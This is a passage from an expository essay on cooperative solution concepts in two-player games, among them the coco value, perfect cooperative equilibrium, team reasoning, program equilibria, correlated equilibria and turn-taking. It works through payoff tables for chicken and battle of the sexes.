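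(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

Every game splits this way, and *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that the split is unique. The *coco value* (short for "cooperative-competitive") gives each player the best payoff in the shared-interest part plus that player's minimax payoff in the zero-sum part. Chicken B splits as follows.

| Driver 1, driver 2 | Original payoffs | Shared-interest part | Zero-sum part |
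|---|---|---|---|
| Concede, concede | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Concede, insist | 1, 7 | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| Insist, concede | 7, 1 | 4, 4 | 3, −3 |
| Insist, insist | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The best payoff in the shared-interest part is 4. In the zero-sum part, both drivers insist because that is better whatever the other does. Both get 0 because a crash hurts them equally. The coco value is therefore (4, 4). The same steps give (3, 3) in Chicken A and (1.5, 1.5) in battle of the sexes. The zero-sum part is worth 0 in every symmetric game, so the players split the largest total equally.

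In Kalai and Kalai's main example, which is not symmetric, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where 40 customers want a hot dog, and a beach, where 100 do. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2. Each does best at the beach whatever the other does, and if both go there they earn $50 and $100. Their total is largest, at $240, if seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 goes to the beach. The zero-sum part is worth $25 to seller 2, so the coco value is $120 − $25 = $95 for seller 1 and $120 + $25 = $145 for seller 2. Seller 1 makes only $40 at the airport, so seller 2 pays her the other $55.

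In a variant, 200 people want hot dogs at the beach on sunny days and nobody does on cloudy days, and only seller 1 knows the weather in advance. Under the best plan, she tells seller 2 the weather. Seller 2 then goes to the beach if it is sunny and the airport if it is cloudy, and seller 1 goes to the other location. Neither "airport" nor "beach" could be labeled "cooperate", because where each seller should go depends on the weather.

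Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms. One of these, monotonicity in actions, states that a player can't benefit from losing an action. This contrasts with the familiar tactic in chicken of visibly throwing away the steering wheel to force the other driver to swerve. If driver 1 in Chicken A can only go straight, driver 2's best reply is to swerve, and driver 1 gets 4. But the coco value of this reduced game is (2.5, 2.5), which gives driver 1 less than the 3 from the full game. In Chicken B, the coco value stays at (4, 4) when driver 1 gives up the option to swerve.

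The theory requires *transferable utility*, meaning that a payment lowers the payer's utility by exactly as much as it raises the recipient's. This matters little in the three standard games, since mutual concession or a fair coin gives both players the coco value on average. But in the unequal battle of the sexes, the players need a payment to reach the coco value of 2.5 each. They always go to Bach, and player 1 pays 1.5 to player 2. Without payments, the most a lottery can give both players is 1.75 each.

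Side payments also remove much of the disagreement between the bargaining rules. Kalai and Kalai consider earlier theories in which each player chooses a threat to carry out if bargaining fails, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule then selects the outcome. With transferable utility and no private information, all three rules give the coco value. Much of the conflict in the unequal battle of the sexes therefore arises because the players cannot compensate each other.

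### Perfect cooperative equilibrium

Rong and Halpern also choose outcomes by their payoffs, but without a disagreement point. They set a threshold for each player, which is the most that player could get if the other gave a best reply. A perfect cooperative equilibrium gives both players at least their thresholds. The max variant shifts both thresholds by the same amount, α, and uses the largest α for which the players can still meet both. The table gives the results for the standard games, first when the players randomise separately, as Rong and Halpern assume, and then when they share a lottery.

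| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's bar | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| α, separate randomising | +2 | −1 | −3.8 | −1 |
| Payoffs | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 1 or 1, 2 |
| α, shared lottery | +2 | −1 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Payoffs | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The max variant always exists, even where α is negative and no outcome meets both thresholds. With a shared lottery, it gives the same payoffs as the first three bargaining rules in these games, and the tie in battle of the sexes disappears.

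In the unequal battle of the sexes, this rule gives yet another answer. The bars are 4 and 2, and a lottery with p = 3/4 leaves both players equally far below them, with payoffs of 3.25 and 1.25. This rule equalises how far the players fall short of what they could hope for, whereas the egalitarian rule equalises their gains over the disagreement point. Player 1 has more to lose, so this rule favours player 1.

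Rong and Halpern compare their concept with the coco value by adding side payments to the game. Each player proposes a deal, which consists of a pair of actions, a payment and a backup action. A trusted third party carries out the deal if the proposals match, and otherwise the players take their backup actions. The max variant then gives the players

(M + m₁ − m₂)/2 and (M − m₁ + m₂)/2,

where M is the largest total payoff and m₁ and m₂ are the minimax payoffs. The coco value has the same formula, except that the minimax payoffs come from the zero-sum part of the game. The two agree in every symmetric game. In the unequal battle of the sexes they differ slightly, because the max variant gives player 1 about 2.57 and player 2 about 2.43.

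The gap is larger in a game Rong and Halpern construct, where player 1 gets more than player 2 in every outcome. The coco value is (3, 2), but the max variant gives (2, 3), because player 2 can hold player 1 down to 1, while player 1 can't hold player 2 below 2. Whether such a threat should count in dividing the gains is a question about fairness, and the two theories rest on different axioms about it.

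Unlike most bargaining theorists, Rong and Halpern also want to predict what people do. Their best evidence comes from the Traveler's Dilemma, in which an airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a sum from $2 to $100. If the sums are equal, both owners receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower sum, plus $2 for the owner who named it and minus $2 for the other. Naming a dollar less than the other owner always earns more than naming the same sum, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $2. The max variant predicts $100. When researchers asked members of the Game Theory Society for strategies, 37 of 51 submitted $90 or more, including ten who submitted $100, and only three submitted $2. The most successful entry was $97.

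The max variant also fits the frequent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let the prize grow. The only Nash equilibrium ends the game at once, but people usually continue for a while. The max variant predicts that they continue almost to the end.

None of this shows whether the concept predicts play in chicken or battle of the sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma, both players reach the predicted outcome by taking the same action, and no other outcome has a larger total payoff. The best common strategy from the previous section gives the same predictions, as do the bargaining rules with an even disagreement point. A useful test would need a game like Chicken B, where the players do best by acting differently and the theories predict different outcomes if the players can't share a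 coin.

### Team reasoning

Bargaining rules suit players who can talk first or use an arbitrator, while *team reasoning* is meant for players who choose separately. Each player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", works out the best combination of actions for the group, and does their part. In Hi-Lo, the earlier game in which choosing H together beats choosing L together, this leads both players to choose H. *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017) reports that people choose H more than 90 per cent of the time in experiments.

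They argue that team reasoning is not the same as altruism. An altruist has different payoffs, which we can represent by changing the numbers in the table. In Hi-Lo, replacing each player's payoff with the team's payoff changes nothing, because they are already identical, so both choosing L is still an equilibrium. Team reasoning instead changes how the players get from the payoffs to a choice.

The theory then has to say what is best for a team. The economist Michael Bacharach required at least that a team prefer one outcome to another if the first is Pareto-superior. Early versions of the theory often used the sum or average of the payoffs as an example, which brings back the problems of the utilitarian rule. Robert Sugden instead requires that team play benefit every member. Each player must get at least the payoff they could guarantee on their own, and the outcome must depend on everyone's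 participation. Sugden's *Team Reasoning and Intentional Cooperation for Mutual Benefit* (2014) describes the members as pursuing common interests without maximising a common utility function. Karpus and Radzvilas note that Sugden's condition doesn't rank the outcomes that meet it. In Hi-Lo, both players choosing L meets the condition, as does both choosing H.

Karpus and Radzvilas supply a ranking. A player's *individual advantage* from an outcome is

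(payoff − reference payoff) / (best possible payoff − reference payoff),

and the *mutual advantage* is the smaller of the two players' individual advantages. The team picks the outcome with the largest mutual advantage, provided that each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee alone. Karpus and Radzvilas discuss several reference payoffs. In their examples, they use the worst payoff that a player could get if both players chose only actions that are best replies to some reasonable belief about the other. In chicken and battle of the sexes, this is the payoff from a crash or a missed meeting, which is 0.

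Their version of chicken has (R, T, S, P) = (4, 10, 1, 0). Mutual concession has a mutual advantage of 40 per cent, while either pure equilibrium has only 10 per cent because the driver who concedes gets only 1. If the drivers randomise separately, each conceding with probability 11/14, they average about 4.32 each, a mutual advantage of 43 per cent. Using a fair coin that both could see to decide who concedes would raise this to 55 per cent.

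The same method selects mutual concession in Chicken A, with a mutual advantage of 75 per cent. In Chicken B, it also selects mutual concession if the drivers can't randomise, with a mutual advantage of 43 per cent. If they randomise separately, it selects each driver conceding four times in five (46 per cent), and if they can share a coin, it selects a fair coin toss (57 per cent).

In battle of the sexes, meeting at Bach gives player 1 an individual advantage of 100 per cent and player 2 an individual advantage of 50 per cent. Meeting at Stravinsky reverses these figures, so both outcomes have a mutual advantage of 50 per cent. The players can't improve on this by randomising separately, so the formula doesn't favour either meeting place. Tossing a shared coin to choose between them breaks the tie and raises the mutual advantage to 75 per cent, but it requires the players to have the coin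 as well as the right way of thinking.

In the unequal battle of the sexes, Bach has a mutual advantage of 50 per cent and Stravinsky only 25 per cent, so both team reasoners go to Bach without needing a coin toss to break a tie. Rescaling either player's payoffs wouldn't change this result, though it could change the utilitarian rule's choice, which is also Bach. With a shared lottery, the team would choose Bach three times in five, as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with disagreement at (0, 0). Both methods measure a player's gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain, and they differ mainly in the baseline from which they measure it.

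*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that team reasoning is too general, because for any Pareto-optimal outcome, one can construct a team goal that justifies it. Always going to Bach and always going to Stravinsky can both be justified this way. The objection applies less to Karpus and Radzvilas, who specify a formula for the team goal, than to team reasoning with no specified goal. But they could have chosen another reference payoff, or used the product of the players' advantages instead of the smaller advantage, and players who reason separately would all have to choose the same formula.

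### Why would anyone comply?

A rule can identify the best outcome without giving either player a reason to bring it about. This objection is stronger in some games than in others. In Chicken A, the first three bargaining rules, the coco value and team reasoning all select mutual concession, but a driver who expects the other to concede gets 4 instead of 3 by going straight.

The objection is much weaker in Chicken B and battle of the sexes, because the recommended lottery chooses between two Nash equilibria. If the coin toss selects Bach and player 1 goes there, player 2 does best by going there too, even if player 2 would have preferred the other result. The players therefore need a coin toss, but they don't need anyone to enforce its result.

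The same holds in the unequal battle of the sexes for every probability in the table. A lottery that picks Bach five times in six is as stable as one that picks it one time in four. The players therefore can't choose between bargaining rules on the basis of compliance, and they have to agree on the probabilities before they draw.

Payments are harder to secure than lotteries. In Kalai and Kalai's example, one player can either decline, which leaves both players with nothing, or make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and earns the other player $3. Under the coco value, she makes the sacrifice and receives $2 in return, which leaves each of them with $1. But once she has made the sacrifice, the other player is better off keeping the $2, and if she foresees this, she declines. Kalai and Kalai suggest that the players could sign a contract.

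Rong and Halpern suggest that players have a reason to comply even without a contract, because a player who abandons a perfect cooperative equilibrium should expect the other to start playing best replies, which would leave the first player no better off in the end. They admit that this kind of cooperation is arguably more fragile than a Nash equilibrium, and that in a single round the other player has no later chance to respond.

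This argument works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply to a defector is to defect. In chicken it favors abandoning mutual concession, because the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which lets the first driver keep the 4. A negative α means that a player could do better than the recommended outcome by deviating if the other player gave a best reply. The max variant still selects an outcome in chicken, but the original argument no longer gives players a reason to stick to it.

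The objection has less force against a team reasoner, because going straight in Chicken A would not be doing her part. But the objection then becomes why she should reason as a member of a team at all. Karpus and Radzvilas treat the question of when people reason this way as a separate one and offer only tentative ideas about it. In Sugden's version, a player may do their part only if they have some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way, which the payoff table can't provide.

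Kalai and Kalai start from games in which players can sign binding contracts. These games have a great many Nash equilibria, so the players could enforce many different outcomes but have no obvious way to choose one. A bargaining rule can make one of these outcomes a focal point, which each player expects the other to aim for. On this view, a cooperative equilibrium requires both a bargaining rule and a means of enforcement, such as programs that read each other's code.

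## Making the chosen outcome an equilibrium of a single play

A player can design a program around a target outcome instead of an action. The program tests the other player's program. If the other program passes, the first program plays its part in the target outcome. Otherwise it plays a fallback that leaves the other player no better off than the target outcome would have.

### A target, a test and a fallback

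The simplest test compares the text of the two programs. Suppose the players have settled on a target, which may require them to act differently or to randomise. Both submit the same program, which plays its seat's part of the target if the other program is identical to it and otherwise holds the other player to the minimax payoff.

If both players submit the same program, the two copies play the target outcome. If one player submits any other text, the original program plays the fallback, and that player gets at most their minimax payoff, even if the new program would have acted the same way. Neither player gains by switching, as long as the target gives both at least their minimax payoffs.

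No program equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax payoff, because the player could always submit a program that ignores the other program and plays a strategy that guarantees this payoff. In chicken that strategy is to concede, and in battle of the sexes it is to concede with probability 2/3.

Together, these arguments prove the folk theorem for program games, which Tennenholtz published in 2004. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the theorem: a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players can produce it by randomising separately. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the older copy-checking program to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and credits Ariel Rubinstein with a folk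 theorem in 1998.

The theorem covers mutual concession in both versions of chicken, but it also covers much less equal outcomes. Suppose in Chicken A driver 1 insists 60 per cent of the time and driver 2 always concedes. They average 3.6 and 1.8, and driver 2 has no reason to change programs because the fallback would give driver 2 at most 1. Caspar Oesterheld gives a similar example from the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026).

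Some target outcomes need no test of the opponent's program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that plays its part of the equilibrium whatever the opponent submits. In battle of the sexes, for example, both players can submit "always go to Bach."

The theorem doesn't cover one important target, the fair coin flip in Chicken B, which gives each driver an average of 4. Drivers who randomise separately can't both average more than 3.2, so the programs need a shared coin to reach 4.

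### Tossing a coin that neither player controls

The players can build the coin into their programs. Before submitting, each player privately picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into their program. The test ignores this one character and requires everything else to be identical. Both programs go to Bach if the two bits match and to Stravinsky if they differ.

If player 2 tries to cheat by always writing 1, player 1's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the bits still match half the time. Either player can make the toss fair by choosing at random, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*.

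In Chicken B, the bits can instead decide who concedes. In either game, a player who submits a different program gets at most the minimax payoff, which is less than the coin toss gives on average. The toss requires each player to submit a program without having seen the other's. If player 2 could read player 1's bit first, player 2 would choose the bit that sends them both to Stravinsky.

The method works for other odds too. In the unequal battle of the sexes, the players go to Bach with probability 3/5 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. To get these odds, each player can write a whole number from 0 to 4, and the programs can add the two numbers and divide by 5. The players go to Bach if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. All five remainders are equally likely as long as one player picks at random.

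Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved the corresponding folk theorem in 2010. In their version, each player chooses a device that commits them to an action depending on the other player's device. Two players can use such devices to reach every individually rational pair of payoffs that a shared lottery could produce. These pairs include every outcome that the bargaining rules selected in these games.

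### Correlated equilibrium and mediators

The players need programs only for the toss in Chicken B and battle of the sexes, but in Chicken A they also need programs to make mutual concession stable. Without programs, drivers average 2.5 if they toss a coin that both see, but they can do better if each sees only part of the result of a random draw.

Suppose a device draws a pair of actions from a lottery whose odds both players know, and shows each player only their own action. The lottery is a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player can expect to gain by playing a different action when the other follows the device. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

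For Chicken A, the device draws one of three cards at random: both drivers concede, only driver 1 concedes, or only driver 2 concedes. A driver told to insist knows that the other will concede, and gets 4 by obeying. A driver told to concede doesn't know which of two cards was drawn. The other driver is equally likely to concede or insist, so conceding and insisting both earn 2 on average. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each averages (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

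No symmetric correlated equilibrium does better. Let x be the probability that both concede and y the probability of each outcome in which only one does. A driver told to concede compares 3x + y from obeying with 4x from insisting, so y must be at least x. Crashes only lower the average payoff, so the best equilibrium has none. Then x + 2y = 1, and the average payoff is 3x + 5y = 3 − y. This is highest when y is as small as possible, and the smallest y that satisfies y ≥ x is 1/3.

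In Chicken B, the same calculation gives an average of 3 + 2y, so the drivers do best with the largest possible y, which is 1/2. This is the ordinary coin flip, and they gain nothing from keeping the instructions private.

To raise their payoffs from 8/3 to 3 in Chicken A, the drivers need a way to make conceding binding. A *mediator* is a third party that plays for anyone who asks it to, and its choice may depend on who has asked. If both drivers delegate, the mediator concedes for both. If only one does, it insists for that driver, and the other gets at most 1. Both therefore delegate and get 3. A mediator achieves the same outcome as a pair of programs with a target and a fallback, but the players have to trust one outside party instead of reading each other's code.

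The table gives the highest payoff that both players can average with each device.

| | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device (mixed equilibrium) | 2 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| A coin that both see | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Private instructions | 2.67 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Programs without a coin | 3 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| Programs or a mediator, with a coin | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |

The fourth row assumes that both players randomise in the same way. Programs without a coin can also stabilise unequal outcomes, such as always meeting at Bach.

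### Proofs with a separate part for each role

The copy test is as fragile as Tennenholtz's original program, because any difference in their text makes two programs reject each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* identifies the same problem in commitment devices that respond to the other device's identity. Such devices cannot cooperate with a different device that would make the same decisions.

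Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for a string that promised cooperation. Oesterheld thought the winning program in an earlier tournament contained words that others looked for but defected anyway.

DUPOC avoids this by looking for a proof of what the other program will do. Its two players normally share one label, but it is easy to rewrite the program with a separate part for each role. If the target is a₁ for player 1 and a₂ for player 2, player 1's program plays a₁ if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that the other program will play a₂. Player 2's program plays a₂ if it finds such a proof that the other will play a₁. A program that finds no proof plays its own fallback.

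The self-fulfilling proof still works after this change. Let p be the statement that the first program plays a₁ and the second plays a₂. A short enough proof of p splits into one proof about each program, so each program finds the proof it is searching for, and p is true. Löb's theorem then applies as it did to DUPOC, so the programs play a₁ and a₂. These can be different actions, but each program must be told whether it is the first or second player, and k must be large enough to cover the extra steps of splitting p into its two halves.

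The argument for stability changes more, because it no longer depends on how R compares with the other payoffs. A deviating program either provably plays its part in the target outcome and gets the target payoff, or it triggers the fallback. If the fallback holds the deviating player to its minimax payoff, any individually rational target is stable.

Choosing the fallback separately also fixes the agreement to meet at Bach. Under DUPOC for Bach, player 2 gained by deviating because player 1's program fell back to Stravinsky. Player 1's program should fall back to Bach instead. It then goes to Bach whether or not it finds a proof, so player 1 could just as well submit "always Bach".

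The coin toss is harder to combine with proofs, because a program that responds only to what the other program does can't read a bit written in the other program's text. But one player can draw a program at random from a suitable set, and the other player's program can identify the drawn program from its behaviour. In this way, proof-based programs can produce any lottery over the outcomes of any game, even if the programs themselves don't randomise.

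Making such a lottery an equilibrium is much harder. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with (R, T, S, P) = (2, 10, 0, 1), where a coin flip over who exploits whom gives each player 5. Proof-based programs can reach this in equilibrium, but only if the players can draw from an unlimited supply of increasingly complicated programs. If there is a limit, the player in the losing role can submit a program just beyond it that lets itself be exploited in every test but defects against the program that was going to exploit it. With such a limit, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2.

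### Programs that run each other

Proofs about another program may be impossible to find if the program is, say, a large neural network. A program can instead run the other one and see what it does, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, each run may start another, but eventually one run cooperates without starting another, and all the earlier runs copy it.

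For other two-player games, the player specifies an opening action and a response to each action the other program might take. Filan suggested a general program that plays its part of the target outcome with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, then plays its part if the other program does the same and punishes it if not. Oesterheld thought that this design probably covers all the equilibria such programs can reach. These *ε-grounded* programs resemble strategies for a repeated game, such as tit for tat, that depend only on the other player's last move.

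In Chicken A, if both drivers use these programs with mutual concession as the target, both concede. Suppose driver 1 switches to a program that insists with probability q. Driver 1's program then insists in driver 2's simulation with probability q, so driver 2's program insists with probability (1 − ε)q. For small q, driver 1 gains about 1 × q from insisting more often and loses about 2 × (1 − ε)q from driver 2's response, so driver 1 doesn't benefit from the switch if ε is at most 1/2.

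In Chicken B, the gain from insisting is 4 instead of 1, and the loss is still 2. If ε is close to zero, a driver who insists with probability q averages about 3 + 2q − 5q². Insisting one time in five raises the average from 3 to 3.2, so mutual concession is not an equilibrium. Harsher punishment can't help, because the other program already insists whenever its simulation shows an insisting driver.

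In general, a player gains by deviating when T − R is greater than R − S, or equivalently when T + S is greater than 2R, which is the condition that separates Chicken B from Chicken A. Programs that simulate each other in this way therefore make mutual concession an equilibrium only where it is at least as good as a coin flip. The copy test and the proof-based program make it an equilibrium in both versions of Chicken.

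Cooper and colleagues developed a more powerful kind of simulating program and identified its limits. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 until one falls below ε, and the count of earlier numbers is its "time step". At step zero, it plays its opening action. At any later step, it simulates all the programs at every earlier step by giving them shortened sequences, then responds to the whole history. This design also works with more than two players. The original program could not handle them because two simulations at each stage would start four more, and the process might never end.

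If each program has its own random numbers, a player can still deviate with probability q in a way that the others detect with probability at most q. The deviating program bases its choice on a number that stays the same in all the simulated runs. The other program's simulations use different numbers from the actual run, so it may punish when the first program hasn't deviated and fail to punish when it has. Mutual concession in Chicken B therefore still can't be achieved in equilibrium.

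Running the other program more than once sometimes solves the problem. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 sends the money whenever a single simulation shows player 2 returning it, player 2 does best to keep everything with probability 1/4, which raises its average payoff from $2 to $2.25. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 returns it in both, player 2 can't gain by keeping everything with any probability. This works because player 1 has no incentive to cheat, so player 2's program never needs to run player 1's.

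This does not work in Chicken B, because both drivers are tempted. Cooper and colleagues prove that a program at a given depth of simulation can detect only deviations at smaller depths. Suppose driver 1 insists whenever her program reaches a certain depth, which happens with probability q. To deter this, driver 2 has to insist with probability at least 4q/(2 + 5q), and can do so only at greater depths. Driver 1 must then deter driver 2 in the same way at still greater depths, and so on. Starting from q = 1, the required probability falls to 0.57, then 0.47, and never drops below 0.4. Both programs would have to reach every depth at least 40 per cent of the time, so they would sometimes run forever. So if the programs' random numbers are separate, no pair that relies on simulation and is sure to finish can make mutual concession stable in Chicken B.

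Giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers solves this problem. The programs are then all at the same time step, so their interaction corresponds to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program can still use private random numbers, but the others can detect this in simulation and punish it. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can reach any payoffs that a shared lottery could produce, as long as every player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. These include the payoffs of mutual concession in both versions of chicken. The programs can also use the shared numbers as the coin in Chicken B and battle of the sexes.

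### Fallbacks that hurt the player who uses them

In equilibrium, no program uses its fallback. The choice of fallback matters when the other player has made a mistake, is stubborn, or has written a harmless program that the test doesn't recognise.

As with DUPOC in chicken, the punishment is to insist, which risks a crash. The threat is credible because a submitted program can't abandon the punishment at the last moment, as a human driver who saw the other coming would want to. But a program that always insists can't back down either.

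A text comparison makes the problem worse because whenever one program detects a mismatch, the other does too. Two drivers who both wanted to concede are therefore certain to crash if their programs differ by a space and each falls back on insisting.

The fallback can be milder. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program might stay somewhat cooperative and punish just enough to make deviating not worthwhile. In Chicken A, suppose the fallback insists with probability f. A driver who always insists against it averages 4(1 − f), which is no more than the target payoff of 3 if f is at least 1/4. A fallback that insists one time in four is therefore enough to deter deviation, and against a driver who always insists anyway, it earns 0.75 on average instead of 0, close to the minimax payoff of 1.

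For each game, the table compares the harshest fallback with a milder one. Of the fallbacks that still deter deviation, the milder one gives two programs the highest payoff when they wrongly reject each other.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target payoff to each player | 3 | 3 | 4 (coin) | 1.5 (coin) |
| Harshest fallback: probability of defecting or insisting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
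| Payoff to each if both use it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Milder fallback: probability of defecting or insisting | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| Payoff to each if both use it | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.94 | 0.75 |

In chicken, the milder fallback recovers most of what the players would otherwise lose through a misunderstanding. It recovers little in battle of the sexes, because two players who can't coordinate meet at most half the time. The players need to know each other's payoffs fairly well, because at these probabilities a player who deviates in the first three games does exactly as well as under the target. If driver 1 values going first a little more than driver 2 believes, the mild fallback no longer deters driver 1 from deviating. In a game where the target barely exceeds the minimax payoff, only the harshest fallback deters deviation.

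The fallback matters less with better tests. Oesterheld proves that several programs written on different principles, including DUPOC, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded program, cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy-checking program defects against all of them, and they defect against it, except that the ε-grounded program still cooperates with probability ε.

The proof for DUPOC and the ε-grounded program doesn't use the payoffs. If DUPOC finds a proof that the ε-grounded program will cooperate, DUPOC cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates without looking or copies DUPOC. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. The same argument shows that both programs concede in chicken if conceding is their shared target. This is an equilibrium in Chicken A for ε up to 1/2, but not in Chicken B, where the player facing the ε-grounded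 program gains by sometimes insisting.

Language models offer another kind of test, because they can read a program and predict what it will do without a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and revealing names removed, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code scrambled.

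If two programs in Chicken A each wrongly rejected the other 12 per cent of the time, independently, and then insisted, both would make this mistake in fewer than 2 per cent of encounters, and the drivers would still average 2.85. But two copies of the same model might make the same mistakes, and would then crash more often. The models were also less accurate on programs that randomise, as the milder fallbacks do.

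## Taking turns in repeated play

Players who meet repeatedly can share the better role by taking turns, without reading each other's code or tossing a coin. For example, one driver goes first today and the other goes first tomorrow. Each driver sometimes insists and sometimes concedes, and the pattern over time makes their play cooperative.

### When taking turns is an equilibrium

Suppose the players repeat the base game with no known end. They value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the *discount factor* δ is between 0 and 1. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. The averages below use δ to discount later rounds.

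In strict alternation, player 1 insists and player 2 concedes in the first round, and they swap roles every round after that. This is an equilibrium at any discount factor. In each round the players play one of the base game's two pure equilibria, so a player who breaks the pattern gets a lower payoff in that round. If the other player keeps to the schedule whatever happens, breaking it doesn't help in later rounds either.

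The player who starts with the better role keeps a small advantage. That player averages (T + δS)/(1 + δ) and the other averages (S + δT)/(1 + δ), a difference of (T − S)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). The difference shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

Mutual concession in chicken needs a threat, because either driver would gain by insisting. Suppose both drivers concede until one of them insists, after which they play the mixed equilibrium forever. In Chicken A, a driver who insists gets 4 once and then 2 per round, which averages 4(1 − δ) + 2δ. This is no more than the 3 per round from mutual concession if δ is at least 1/2. The drivers could instead agree that whoever insists first must then concede forever while the other insists. This holds the offender to the minimax payoff of 1, the harshest possible punishment, and lowers the required δ to 1/3.

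| | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation, player who goes first (δ = 0.9) | 2.58 | 4.16 | 1.53 |
| Alternation, player who goes second (δ = 0.9) | 2.42 | 3.84 | 1.47 |
| Both always concede | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest δ that supports mutual concession, mixed equilibrium as punishment | 1/2 | 5/7 | none |
| Lowest δ that supports mutual concession, harshest punishment | 1/3 | 2/3 | none |

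Patient drivers in Chicken A do better if both keep conceding than if they take turns. In Chicken B, the driver who goes second gets at least 3 from alternation once δ reaches 1/2. So drivers patient enough to sustain mutual concession there would both get more by alternating.

A known last round doesn't disturb alternation either. It does prevent both drivers from conceding in the last round of Chicken A, but they can still both concede in most rounds. In ten rounds without discounting, they could both concede for eight rounds and then take turns insisting for the last two. A driver who insisted in the eighth round would gain 1. If the punishment was to concede while the other driver insisted in both remaining rounds, that driver would get 2 from them instead of 5. This doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the last round has only one equilibrium, so the players can't punish a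 defection by switching to a worse one.

Players can also use a schedule in place of a lottery with unequal odds. If two concert-goers want to hear Bach three times in five, they can go to Bach in three rounds out of every five. Every such schedule is an equilibrium, including always going to Bach, so repetition lets the players share, but sharing isn't the only stable arrangement.

### Deciding who goes first

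Two players who have never spoken may both like the idea of alternating and still both insist on their preferred outcome in the first round. To start alternating, they need some way to end up in different roles.

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the players have identical preferences but don't know how their partners will respond when a game has several equilibria. Imagine two people who want to meet at either of two equally good places and have no shared names for them. They miss each other on the first day. If both go back to where they were, or both switch, they will miss each other again. Exactly one of them should switch, but they have no way to know which one, so each might as well choose at random. They then have an even chance of meeting each day.

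Once the players have met, they can use that meeting as a precedent, because "do what we did yesterday" means the same thing to both. History can help even before they meet. If there are three places and they miss each other on the first day, only one place remains that neither has tried, and both can go there the next day. Haller and Crawford analyse examples in which players sometimes choose an action that is worse for them in the current round, hoping to create a useful precedent.

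People find such rules when the task is easy enough. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited the information players had and how much they had to work out. Irrelevant information and a more complex task hindered this learning, and some players missed the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

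In battle of the sexes, repeating the first successful meeting would suit one player better than the other. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, use the first success to assign turns instead. Their strategy works as follows:

1. In the first round, each player independently insists with probability p.
2. If both insist or both concede, they randomise again in the next round.
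3. Once one insists and the other concedes, each copies what the other did in the previous round, so the roles swap every time.
4. If anyone breaks the pattern, they go back to randomising.

To find p, let H be the total discounted payoff of a player who starts the alternation by insisting, L that of a player who starts it by conceding, and V that of a player who is still randomising. A player is willing to randomise only if insisting and conceding are equally good:

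p(P + δV) + (1 − p)H = pL + (1 − p)(R + δV).

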